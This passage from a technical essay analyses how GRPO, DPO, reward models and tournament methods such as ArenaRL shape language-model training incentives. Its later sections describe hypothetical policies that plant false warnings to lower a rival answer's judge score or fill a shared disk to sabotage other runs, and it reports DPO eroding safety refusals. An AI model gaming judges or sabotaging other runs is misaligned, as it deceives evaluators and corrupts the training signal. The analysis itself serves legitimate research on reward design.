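\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]
&=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\\
&=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).
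\end{aligned}
$$

Plain REINFORCE maximizes the average of $p$ over prompts, while GRPO, in this idealized form, maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. This function increases with $p$ from 0 to 1, so on a single prompt the two objectives favor the same policy. But they weight improvements differently. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020.

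This matters when a model cannot improve on every prompt at once. Suppose one policy solves a hard prompt 1% of the time and a medium one 60% of the time, while another solves them 5% and 54% of the time. The first has the higher average success rate (30.5% against 29.5%), but GRPO would favor the second because its total on the arcsine scale is higher (2.10 against 1.97). Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain average. They also note that both have the same best possible policy if the model is flexible enough to get every prompt right.

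#### Finite groups

Real groups are often too small for the arcsine to be a good description. Davis and Recht also give an exact result for any group size, which we can follow with the table of four answers. If one of the other three answers is right, a right answer gets an advantage of 1.00 and a wrong one gets −0.58, a gap of 1.58. The gap is also 1.58 if two of the others are right, and it is 1.73 if none or all of them are. Averaging these gaps over the chances of each case gives the weight by which GRPO multiplies $\nabla p$. Their formula gives these weights for a hard prompt and a medium one:

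| Group size | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.61 | 1.86 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 6.74 | 1.98 | 3.4 |
| Very large | 10.05 | 2.00 | 5.0 |

The extra weight on hard prompts almost disappears in small groups. With four samples and a success rate of 1%, about 96% of groups contain no right answer and contribute nothing to the update. Some systems skip such groups. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mentions a GRPO variant called DAPO, which filters out prompts whose answers all have the same reward. All the weights in the table are positive, and so is the gap in every possible group, so for right-or-wrong rewards the average update on a prompt points toward a higher success rate at every group size.

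#### Which prompts get the most weight

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias. Yu and colleagues find a difficulty bias that instead favors prompts of medium difficulty. They sum the absolute advantages in a group and get $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. The sum is largest when half the answers are right.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. In a group of eight answers, the absolute advantages add up to 8 if four are right (a medium prompt) and to 5.29 if only one is (a hard prompt). Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals would be 4 and 1.75. The medium prompt has the larger total either way, but the division raises the hard prompt's total from 44% to 66% of the medium prompt's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the bias as giving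 larger advantages to very easy and very hard prompts than to evenly split ones. That is true only of the rare answer in such a group. A single right answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, but each wrong one has only −0.38, compared with 1 and −1 in an evenly split group.

Yu and colleagues tried giving more weight to harder or easier prompts and found that learning went best when training emphasized easier prompts first and harder ones later. A fixed weighting can't make this shift, so neither GRPO's weighting nor the plain average is likely to be best for a whole training run.

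Other methods divide by something other than the standard deviation, or don't divide at all. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them by treating each update as a step toward a target distribution over the sampled answers. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the target gives the right answer a probability of 48% if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, 77% if it also divides by the standard deviation, and 95% if it instead divides by the mean, as MaxRL does. The methods all rank the sampled answers in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they favor the best one.

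### Dr. GRPO and the length of answers

GRPO's objective also divides by the number of tokens in each answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token carries a weight of −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones, and long right answers are encouraged less per token.

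Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO, became steadily longer during training. Many people took the increase as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which doesn't divide by the length of the answer or by the standard deviation. As Vojnovic and Yun also show, without the standard deviation the algorithm again maximizes ordinary expected reward, up to the constant factor $1-1/G$.

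Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The model reached 43.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 16.7% for the base model with the same prompt format. This gain shows that the training worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. They report that models trained with Dr. GRPO performed about as well on reasoning as those trained with GRPO and used tokens more efficiently, because their wrong answers didn't keep getting longer.

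How much the length bias matters in GRPO is less certain. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found the bias and traced much of it to training on wrong answers. In a different fine-tuning method, using both right and wrong answers also led to longer outputs than using only right ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers on 100 GSM8K problems grew from an average of 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 late in training, while right answers stayed at 212. The 14-token difference could easily be noise, since 100 problems produce a limited number of wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer.

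This bias depends on the length of the sample's own text. It isn't a form of competition, because a policy that writes longer wrong answers doesn't lower the reward of any other answer.

### Groups of two and the attitude to risk

When rewards can take only two values, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets but not the direction of training on any one prompt. It can change the direction too if rewards can take more than two values.

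The clearest case is a group of two. There is only one other reward, so $s = 0$ and the advantage reduces to $d/|d|$. The higher-scoring sample gets 1 and the lower-scoring one gets −1, whether the difference is 0.5 or 0.001. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO then works like a method based on pairwise preferences, which uses only the information about which of two answers is better. Training favors the answer that wins more often, which may not be the one with the higher average reward.

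Suppose a policy can approach a task in two ways and chooses each half the time. Approach A always earns a reward of 0.6. Approach B earns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1.0 with probability 0.4, averaging 0.7. When the algorithm compares an A with a B, normalization gives the higher reward an advantage of 1 and the lower reward an advantage of −1. A has the higher reward 60% of the time, so its average advantage in these mixed pairs is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and B's is −0.2. Pairs of the same kind favor neither approach, so training makes A more likely even though B earns more on average. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the average advantages in mixed pairs would be −0.05 for A and 0.05 for B, and training would favor B.

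The effect can be large. Vojnovic and Yun derive a formula for the probabilities at which training in groups of two settles, given the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$ and a reference model that chooses A and B equally often, the policy ends up choosing A 91% of the time, and its average reward falls from 0.65 to 0.61.

Larger groups help because the divisor then depends more on the usual spread of rewards and less on the particular rewards sampled. When the policy chooses A half the time, A's average advantage over all groups is 0.10 in groups of two, 0.09 in groups of three and 0.04 in groups of four. It is slightly negative in groups of five, at −0.01, and falls to −0.28 in very large groups, where the update clearly favors B.

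But a larger group doesn't help if B is rare. When a single B appears among samples of A, the others all have a reward of 0.6 and $s$ is again zero. B's advantage is then $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it earns 1.0 and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it earns 0.5. In a group of 64, these values are about 7.9 and −7.9, and B's average advantage is −1.6 because it earns 0.5 more often than 1.0. A policy that almost always chooses A will therefore become even less likely to choose B, as long as its groups seldom contain two samples of B.

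The reversal depends on B's reward varying between attempts. This could happen because the grader sometimes makes mistakes, or because some attempts at B work and others fail, and the policy can't predict which will.

Training in pairs can favor either a safe choice or a gamble, depending on which wins more often. In this example, it favors a certain 0.6 over a gamble with a higher average. But if B earned 0.7 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, training would make B more likely, because B would beat A 60% of the time even though its average would be only 0.42. The margin of a win or loss has no effect in a group of two.

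Relative scoring can thus lead a policy to give up some of its own reward. Spite also requires harm to another sample, but a policy that switches to A doesn't reduce what any other sample earns. B earns 0.5 or 1.0 with the same probabilities whether the sample beside it is an A or another B.

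## Pairwise comparisons and Bradley-Terry reward models

A rule can check that 17 × 24 is 408, but not whether a travel plan is good. For tasks like that, developers usually ask people or other models which of two answers is better. Each judgment has a winner and a loser. Most developers use these judgments to train a reward model that scores every answer separately, so the comparisons are finished before the policy's own training begins. Some newer methods keep comparing the policy's samples with each other throughout training, which makes the question of harm harder to answer.

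### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every answer a positive strength. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is answer 1's share of their combined strength, so an answer of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If we write each strength as $e^{s}$, where the score $s$ can be any number, the probability becomes

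$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2).$$

The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_1}$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1.

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the first answer wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores gives 7 and 6, and the probability is still 0.73. Comparisons can therefore determine scores only up to a constant. Since judges compare answers to the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 7 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. The size of the difference between two scores on the same prompt does affect the probability, which would rise to 0.88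 for scores of 4 and 2.

A baseline removes the arbitrary constant. The average of 7 and 6 is 6.5 and the average of 2 and 1 is 1.5, so the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 in both cases. Without a baseline, the constant would still drop out of the expected update, as the baseline proof shows, but it would add noise. Subtracting the group average from Bradley-Terry scores therefore discards a meaningless number rather than making the samples rivals.

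### Fitting the reward model

The training data for a reward model consist of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The training algorithm looks for a scoring function $r$ that makes the recorded judgments as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal as

$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

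The derivative of $\log\sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$, which determines how strongly each comparison affects the reward model's scores. It is 0.73 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point lower than the rejected one, 0.27 if it scores it 1 point higher, and less than 0.01 if it scores it 5 points higher. Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. At this stage, training changes the reward model's weights, not the policy's, and both answers were finished before the judge saw them.

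The second stage trains the policy using the finished reward model, which now takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number. An answer that scores 2 gets the same score whether another answer in its comparison group scores 1 or 7. The samples are isolated, and the baseline proof applies to them as it does to answers that a rule checks.

Munos and colleagues observe that the score still contains an implicit comparison with the answers in the reward model's training data. Those answers are fixed, however, so a new sample cannot do anything to them. (If developers later refit the reward model to comparisons of newer answers, those answers can affect the scores of future ones, but too late to change their own advantages.)

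### Elo ratings and chess players

Munos and colleagues liken reward-model scores to Elo ratings, which estimate the strength of chess players from their results. The Elo and Bradley-Terry formulas are the same apart from scale. A lead of 174 Elo points corresponds to a lead of 1 in Bradley-Terry scores, and gives the stronger player an expected 73% of the game points.

The things being rated are very different. Each move a chess player makes changes the position the opponent faces, and the player carries the rating into the next tournament. In a common version of the system, the winner of a game between equals gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. If two players are competing for one place on a team, one might keep the other awake all night before the last round, even though he loses sleep too. If he loses 10 points as a result and his rival loses 30, he gets the place. The rating formula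 describes only how often each player wins, whatever the reason, so it would record this sabotage as a difference in strength.

Player rating systems and Bradley-Terry reward models use the same formula to turn score differences into probabilities, but the answers a reward model compares are not players. Neither answer affects how the other is written, and neither goes on to further matches.

One problem with Elo ratings does carry over to reward models. Munos and colleagues show that maximizing the score can differ from maximizing the chance of winning, even when the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judgments perfectly. Suppose one policy's answers always score 0, while another's score 5 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. The second policy's answer wins with probability $0.3\times0.993+0.7\times0.269$, or about 0.49. Training on scores would favor the second policy,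 although judges would prefer the first one's answers slightly more often. This is the reverse of what happened with GRPO in groups of two, where only the number of wins mattered. The two kinds of training favor different levels of risk, but neither makes one answer reduce another's reward.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that a constant per prompt makes no difference. If a policy maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, then, as Vojnovic and Yun note, its probabilities have the form

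$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term would be very hard to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we put the rewards of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ into the Bradley-Terry formula:

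$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO changes the policy's weights to make the recorded preferences more probable under this formula, using the policy's probabilities in place of the reward model.

#### When both answers lose probability

The DPO formula depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, not on either probability alone. Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and gives the preferred answer a probability of 10% and the rejected one 5%. After some training, the probabilities are 8% and 1%. The preferred answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now eight times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. Yet both answers have become less likely, and other answers, which no judge compared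 with them, have gained 6 percentage points.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for preferred answers becoming less likely during training. They studied it in a simple setting, where a model reads a statement and says whether it agrees, using a single token. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token and then ran DPO on one prompt. The probability of the preferred token fell in every case. With Llama-3-8B and a preference for "Yes" over "No", it dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. That was mostly harmless, because the probability went to variants such as a lowercase "yes". With OLMo-1B and a preference for "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely.

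Razin and colleagues explain this by the way the model represents tokens. The model computes each token's logit by multiplying that token's vector with its internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point toward the vector of a quite different token.

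A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let "Yes" have the value 1, "No" −1 and "Never" −1.2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is 0.2, so the state moves up by some multiple of 0.2. If it moves by 0.2, the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.2, while the logits of "No" and "Never" fall by 0.2 and 0.24. "No" gains 0.04 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 0.4 on "No" and 0.44 on "Never".

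The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs that favored refusing unsafe requests, and it went from refusing 74.4% of a set of such requests to refusing 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations largely prevented this, and worked better than adding a term to the objective that directly raises the probability of preferred answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers also lose probability on data the model did not see during training.

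In the example with 10% and 5%, the preferred answer loses 2 points and the rejected answer loses 4, and the wider gap counts as an improvement under the training objective. This resembles the exam graded on a curve, except that there one student caused the other's loss by hiding a book. Here, both texts come from a dataset, and the algorithm changes the weights that determine their probabilities. Nothing in either text lowers the other's probability. "No" and "Never" fell together because their vectors were similar.

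DPO also does not select for obstruction here, because the answer that became more likely, "Yes", was not in the comparison. The change harms the model's users, who get the opposite of the answer that the judges preferred.

### Win rates within a group

Other methods compare the policy's samples with each other during training, usually because separate scores become uninformative when the answers in a group are about equally good. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade the same runs repeatedly and found that a run's score varied between gradings about as much as scores varied between runs. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns this noise into advantages of normal size.

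Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, saw a related problem in models that generate images. As training went on, scores kept rising while the images got worse. With one reward model they became oversaturated, and with another unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO instead shows a judge model every pair of images in the group and uses each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,i\succ j\,],$$

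where the indicator is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes GRPO advantages from the win rates.

Wang and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. On their own benchmark, which tests whether images match their descriptions, the model scored 61.30 before training, 63.62 after training with the best of the separate reward models, and 69.46 after training with Pref-GRPO. The Pref-GRPO version also did better than the others on three measures of image quality that none of the training runs had used.

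Pref-GRPO gives several reasons for the improvement, including that win rates are more spread out than scores. The wider spread can't matter much by itself, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Four images with win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do four images with scores of 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. Win rates help if the judge puts the images in a better order, or if small errors in the scores would have distorted the gaps between images. The judge in Pref-GRPO was also a different model from the graders used for comparison, so part of the gain may be due to a better judge.

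#### A fixed total

When rewards are win rates, a better answer can lower the rewards of other answers in its group, which cannot happen when a reward model scores each answer alone. Each comparison produces one win if there are no ties, so the win rates in a group of G answers always add up to G/2. In a group of four, if an answer wins one more comparison, its win rate rises by 1/3 and the losing answer's falls by 1/3.

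Such a reward still makes spite impossible, as with the countdown answers scored in pairs, provided the judge's verdict on each pair depends only on how good the two answers are. One answer can lower another's win rate only by beating it, which also raises the winner's own win rate.

Because the win rates in a group have a fixed total, their average is always one half, whatever the answers are. Subtracting the group average therefore means subtracting a constant. Before any division by the standard deviation, a sample's advantage is its own win rate minus 0.5, so it can't rise unless the win rate does. This differs from the textbook example, where hiding the book could raise a student's curved grade without raising their mark.

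*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* lists Pref-GRPO among the methods with group-dependent rewards and describes its win rates as harmless when used alone. When win rates are combined with an ordinary quality score, however, GRPO gives them G/(G − 1) times their intended weight relative to that score, which is about 14% too much in a group of eight. This happens because a higher quality score also raises the group average, which cancels 1/G of its effect on the advantage, while a higher win rate does not change the average.

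#### A tournament step by step

Comparing every pair becomes expensive when a sample is a long run of searches and tool calls. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons, and a group of 16 requires 120. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number with a knockout tournament. For each prompt, ArenaRL goes through these steps:

1. The policy produces a group of N runs. One of them, the anchor, uses the most probable token at every step, and the other N − 1 involve chance.
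2. A judge model reads each of the other runs together with the anchor and gives both a score. It does this twice, with the runs in opposite orders, and the algorithm adds the two scores to offset any preference for the run in first or second place. The anchor's own score is its average over all these comparisons. The scores give a provisional ranking.
3. The provisional ranking determines who meets whom. The best run meets the worst, as in a tennis draw, so that strong runs don't eliminate each other early. The run with the higher score in each match advances.
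4. The final rank depends on how far a run got. Average scores from earlier matches decide the order of runs that went out in the same round.
5. The algorithm turns ranks, counted from 0 for the winner, into rewards, from which it computes advantages as GRPO does:

$$r_i=1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}.$$

6. The update is also the same as in GRPO, with clipping and a penalty for drift.

With eight runs, steps 2 and 3 take seven comparisons each, for a total of 14, half the 28 needed to compare all pairs. The rewards are always 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0, and the advantages run from 1.53 for first place to −1.53 for last. Every group has the same eight advantages, so a run's advantage depends only on its rank. If a run lost a match on purpose so that a rival would face a stronger opponent, its own rank and advantage would fall, however badly the rival then did.

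Zhang and colleagues tested the method on planning tasks such as organizing one-day city trips and comparing means of transport. They started from Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuned on worked examples, and measured how often two judge models preferred its output to a plan from a strong commercial model. The fine-tuned model won 16.4% of the comparisons. GRPO with separate scores left this figure unchanged, while ArenaRL raised it to 41.8%. In a separate test with groups of eight, the knockout format reached 32.5%, close to the 32.9% from comparing all pairs.

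The difference between GRPO and ArenaRL is large, but pairwise comparison may not account for all of it. ArenaRL's judge received each run's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final answer, while GRPO's judge received only the answer. The final evaluation was also more like ArenaRL's training than GRPO's, because it too used models to compare two outputs, taking into account how each was produced.

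### Preference games

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that Bradley-Terry scores force preferences to be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Real judgments can form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which these scores can't represent.

An example from Munos and colleagues has three answers, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. The first group always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Two thirds of all judgments therefore favor B over A, and the same share favor A over C and C over B. No set of scores can put B above A, A above C and C above B. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the reward model gives the three answers equal scores.

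A small change in the population can then change the policy's answer. If the first group shrinks to 23% and the others grow to 38% each, A gets the highest score. A policy that maximizes this score will always answer A, although 62% of judgments still favor B over A. If the first group is instead slightly larger than the others, the policy will always answer B.

Munos and colleagues therefore replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and estimates the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. Training looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

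$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In the example with the smaller first group, the equilibrium policy answers A and B 38% of the time each and C 23%. This policy changes smoothly with the population rather than jumping from one answer to another.

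This is a real two-player game, and its payoffs have a constant sum. If one policy wins with probability 0.6, the other wins with probability 0.4. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the same fact in matrix form, with each preference and its reverse adding up to one. When the two policies are the same, each wins half the time, so a policy's win rate against itself can't show whether it is improving. With a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the equilibrium is unique. According to Vojnovic and Yun, it satisfies

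$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\mathcal P(y\succ\pi)/\beta\big),$$

which has the same form as the solution for a reward model, except that the chance of beating the policy's own answers has replaced the score.

When preferences form a cycle, it is difficult to find the equilibrium by self-play, in which both answers are drawn from the current policy. If the policy mostly answers A, then B wins most often and becomes more common. Once B is common, C wins most often, and once C is common, A does. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that GRPO's update with this kind of reward is not the gradient of any objective, so there may be no quantity that improves during training.

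Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, which draws only one of the two answers from the current policy and the other from a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies. The mixture multiplies powers of the two policies' probabilities and rescales the results. If the current policy gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10% and the initial policy gives them 50% each, a mixture with equal weights gives them 75% and 25%. The preference model compares the two drawn answers, and the result is the reward for the current policy's answer. Because the mixture always includes the initial policy, the current policy converges to the equilibrium. The proof covers policies with a separate probability for each answer, so it can guide work on language models but doesn't guarantee that they converge.

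The players have opposed interests but very few ways to act on them. Each move is a complete text, which the policy writes without seeing the other text. A chess player can win by making the opponent's position worse, but here an answer normally wins only because the judge likes it better, and the developers wanted answers that judges like better. The same reasoning applies to GRPO in groups of two, where the payoff has the same form.

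### When one judge reads both answers

When a judge reads two answers together, one answer can lower the other's score. Zhang and colleagues give their judge both runs at once, and it returns a score for each. Suppose two travel plans would each score 8, but the first adds the remark "Beware of plans that send you through the old town, which is closed for roadworks", and the second does go through the old town. The claim is false, but the judge treats it as true and lowers the second plan's score to 5. It also takes a point off the first plan for the digression, so the first plan wins by 7 to 5.

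If the payoff is the judge's score, the remark is spite, because it lowered the plan's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. The remark is selfish harm if the payoff is instead the result of the match. A tournament would reinforce it in either case.

The policy can write such a remark without seeing the other plan. Both plans come from the same policy and respond to the same prompt, so a warning against what the policy typically suggests will often apply to the other plan. As the remark becomes common, it stops giving one plan an advantage over the other. When both plans contain it, each loses 1 point for its own remark and 3 for the other's, and they tie at 4 to 4. But a plan that left the remark out would lose by 5 to 7, so training would not remove it. The judge would end up scoring every plan lower than at the start, while the average win rate would stay at one half throughout.

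Presenting the runs in both orders doesn't stop a run from winning through a remark about its rival, because the judge reads the remark each time. ArenaRL's results don't show whether trained models exploit this, because such a win counts the same as a win through a better plan, and the judges in the final evaluation also read both outputs together. A direct test would remove such remarks from the winning runs and check whether those runs still win when the judge repeats the comparisons.

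The most reliable remedy is to score each answer separately. An answer may still impress the judge with a false claim, and training may reinforce that claim, but the claim can't lower another answer's score if the judge never reads the two together. This also holds for a reward model that developers fit to joint comparisons, because it scores each new answer alone. If such claims swayed the original judges, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that contain them, which would be a flaw in the reward.

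Scoring answers separately gives noisy scores for similar answers, which is the problem that led to these methods. A compromise is to have the judge read each answer beside the same reference text and to use the resulting score as the reward. A remark in one answer could then lower the score of the reference, but not that of another answer. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar, ranking runs only by their comparisons with the anchor. With groups of eight, the win rate was 27.8%, compared with 16.4% before reinforcement learning and 32.5% with the full tournament.

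## When comparison does reward harm: samples that can affect one another

The travel plan with the false warning could lower another plan's score because one judge read both. Runs of a task can also affect each other directly, for instance if they share files, memory or a network. Whether training reinforces harm in such cases depends on how much the harmful act lowers the reward of the sample that does it, how much it lowers the rewards of the others, and which rewards go into the baseline.

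Suppose eight runs of a coding task share a disk. The reward is the fraction of tests that a run's program passes, and every run would normally get 1. In one run, the model fills most of the disk with useless files. This takes time, so the run passes fewer tests and its reward falls by $c=0.05$. The other seven runs can no longer save all their work, and their rewards fall by $d=0.1$ each. The act is spite because it lowers the run's own reward as well as the others'.

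The rewards are now 0.95 for that run and 0.90 for each of the others. Compared with the average of the others, the run had an advantage of 0 before the act and has 0.05 after it, although its reward has fallen. In general, its own reward changes by $-c$ and the average of the others by $-d$, so its advantage changes by $d-c$. Other ways of computing the advantage give very different results:

| Reward used | Baseline | Change in advantage | With the numbers above |
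|---|---|---|---|
| The run's own | Average of the other G − 1 runs | $d-c$ | +0.05 |
| The run's own | Critic that sees only the prompt | $-c$ | −0.05 |
| Total of the whole group | Critic that sees only the prompt | $-c-(G-1)d$ | −0.75 |

If a critic supplies the baseline, damage to the other runs has no effect on the advantage, and the reward the run itself loses is enough to make the harmful act less likely. If the reward is the group's total, the damage also lowers the advantage. This requires a baseline from outside the group, because if every run received the same total and the algorithm subtracted the group's average, all eight advantages would be zero.

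GRPO includes the run's own reward in the average, which shrinks the gain from 0.05 to about 0.044. If the seven other runs have equal rewards, dividing by the standard deviation then raises it to 2.65, however small the lead is. When rewards also differ for other reasons, the normalized gain is smaller, but the run still gains if the others all lose the same amount, because the spread among their rewards doesn't change.

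The policy gains nothing from this. Once all eight runs do it, each loses 0.05 from its own act and 0.1 from each of the seven others, for a total of $0.05+7\times0.1=0.75$, which leaves a reward of 0.25. If one run then left the disk alone, its reward would rise to 0.30, but the other seven would rise to 0.35, so its advantage would be −0.05. Training therefore continues to favor the act even though every run would get a higher reward if none of them did it.

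### Why the baseline proof fails here

The baseline proof requires the baseline to be the same number whichever answer the policy gives. Let $q$ be the probability that a run fills the disk, and let $b_0$ be the average reward that the other runs can expect if it doesn't. If it does, they can expect $b_0-d$. The term that the baseline subtracts from the average update was zero in the proof, but now it is

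$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_y b(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) &= (b_0-d)\,\nabla q + b_0\,\nabla(1-q)\\
&= -d\,\nabla q.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting this adds $d\,\nabla q$ to the update, while the run's own loss contributes $-c\,\nabla q$. The sum is $(d-c)\,\nabla q$, so the update raises $q$ whenever $d > c$. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics processors, treats another run's reward as independent of the current answer "under independent rollouts" in its derivation, an assumption that fails here.

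*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves more generally that, up to a constant factor, the expected update is the gradient of a sample's own reward plus $\alpha$ times the gradient of its effect on its groupmates' total reward. The weight $\alpha$ is $-1/(G-1)$ when the baseline is the group average and 0 when the baseline does not depend on the group. In the true gradient of the group's combined reward, $\alpha$ is 1. Filling the disk changes the groupmates' total reward by $-(G-1)d$, and multiplying this change by each value of $\alpha$ gives the three rows of the table.

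The theorem assumes that the policy samples its answers independently, so that one answer can change another's reward but not its text. Runs on a shared disk may break this assumption, since a model that finds the disk full may act differently. The calculation with $q$ still works if $d$ stands for the whole average loss, including the effects of the other runs' reactions.

The same formula applies to help. If an act lowers a run's own reward by 0.05 and raises the reward of each other run by 0.1, the group's total reward rises by 0.65, but the helpful run's advantage falls by 0.15. With a critic, it would fall by only 0.05. Comparison within a group of interacting samples therefore discourages help more strongly than the helpful run's lost reward alone would.

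### Spite without sabotage

An act can meet the definition of spite without looking hostile. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a survey question and 40% answer "no", and developers want a policy that reproduces these shares. One reward that *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* analyzes is twice the human share of the sample's answer, minus the fraction of its groupmates that give the same answer. In a group of two, the rewards are as follows, with the sample's own reward first and its groupmate's second:

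| | Groupmate answers "yes" | Groupmate answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample answers "yes"** | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| **Sample answers "no"** | 0.8, 1.2 | −0.2, −0.2 |

If the policy already answers "yes" 90% of the time, answering "yes" instead of "no" lowers a sample's expected reward from 0.70 to 0.30 and its groupmate's from 1.06 to 0.26. The sample loses 0.40 and its groupmate loses 0.80, so answering "yes" is spite by the definition used here. Because the sample gains 0.40 relative to its groupmate, training makes "yes" even more likely.

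Training with groups of two ends with a policy that always says "yes". A baseline that ignores the group would lead to a policy that says "yes" 70% of the time, where both answers earn the same expected reward. The true gradient of the combined reward leads to 60%, as the developers intended. With groups of eight, the group baseline leads to about 73%. As groups get larger, the result approaches 70% rather than the intended 60%.

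The paper tested this kind of training on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. With two samples per question, GRPO moved a 9-billion-parameter model toward the majority answer. The squared distance between its answers and the human ones rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after. A method the paper calls Team-GRPO reduced the distance to 0.08.

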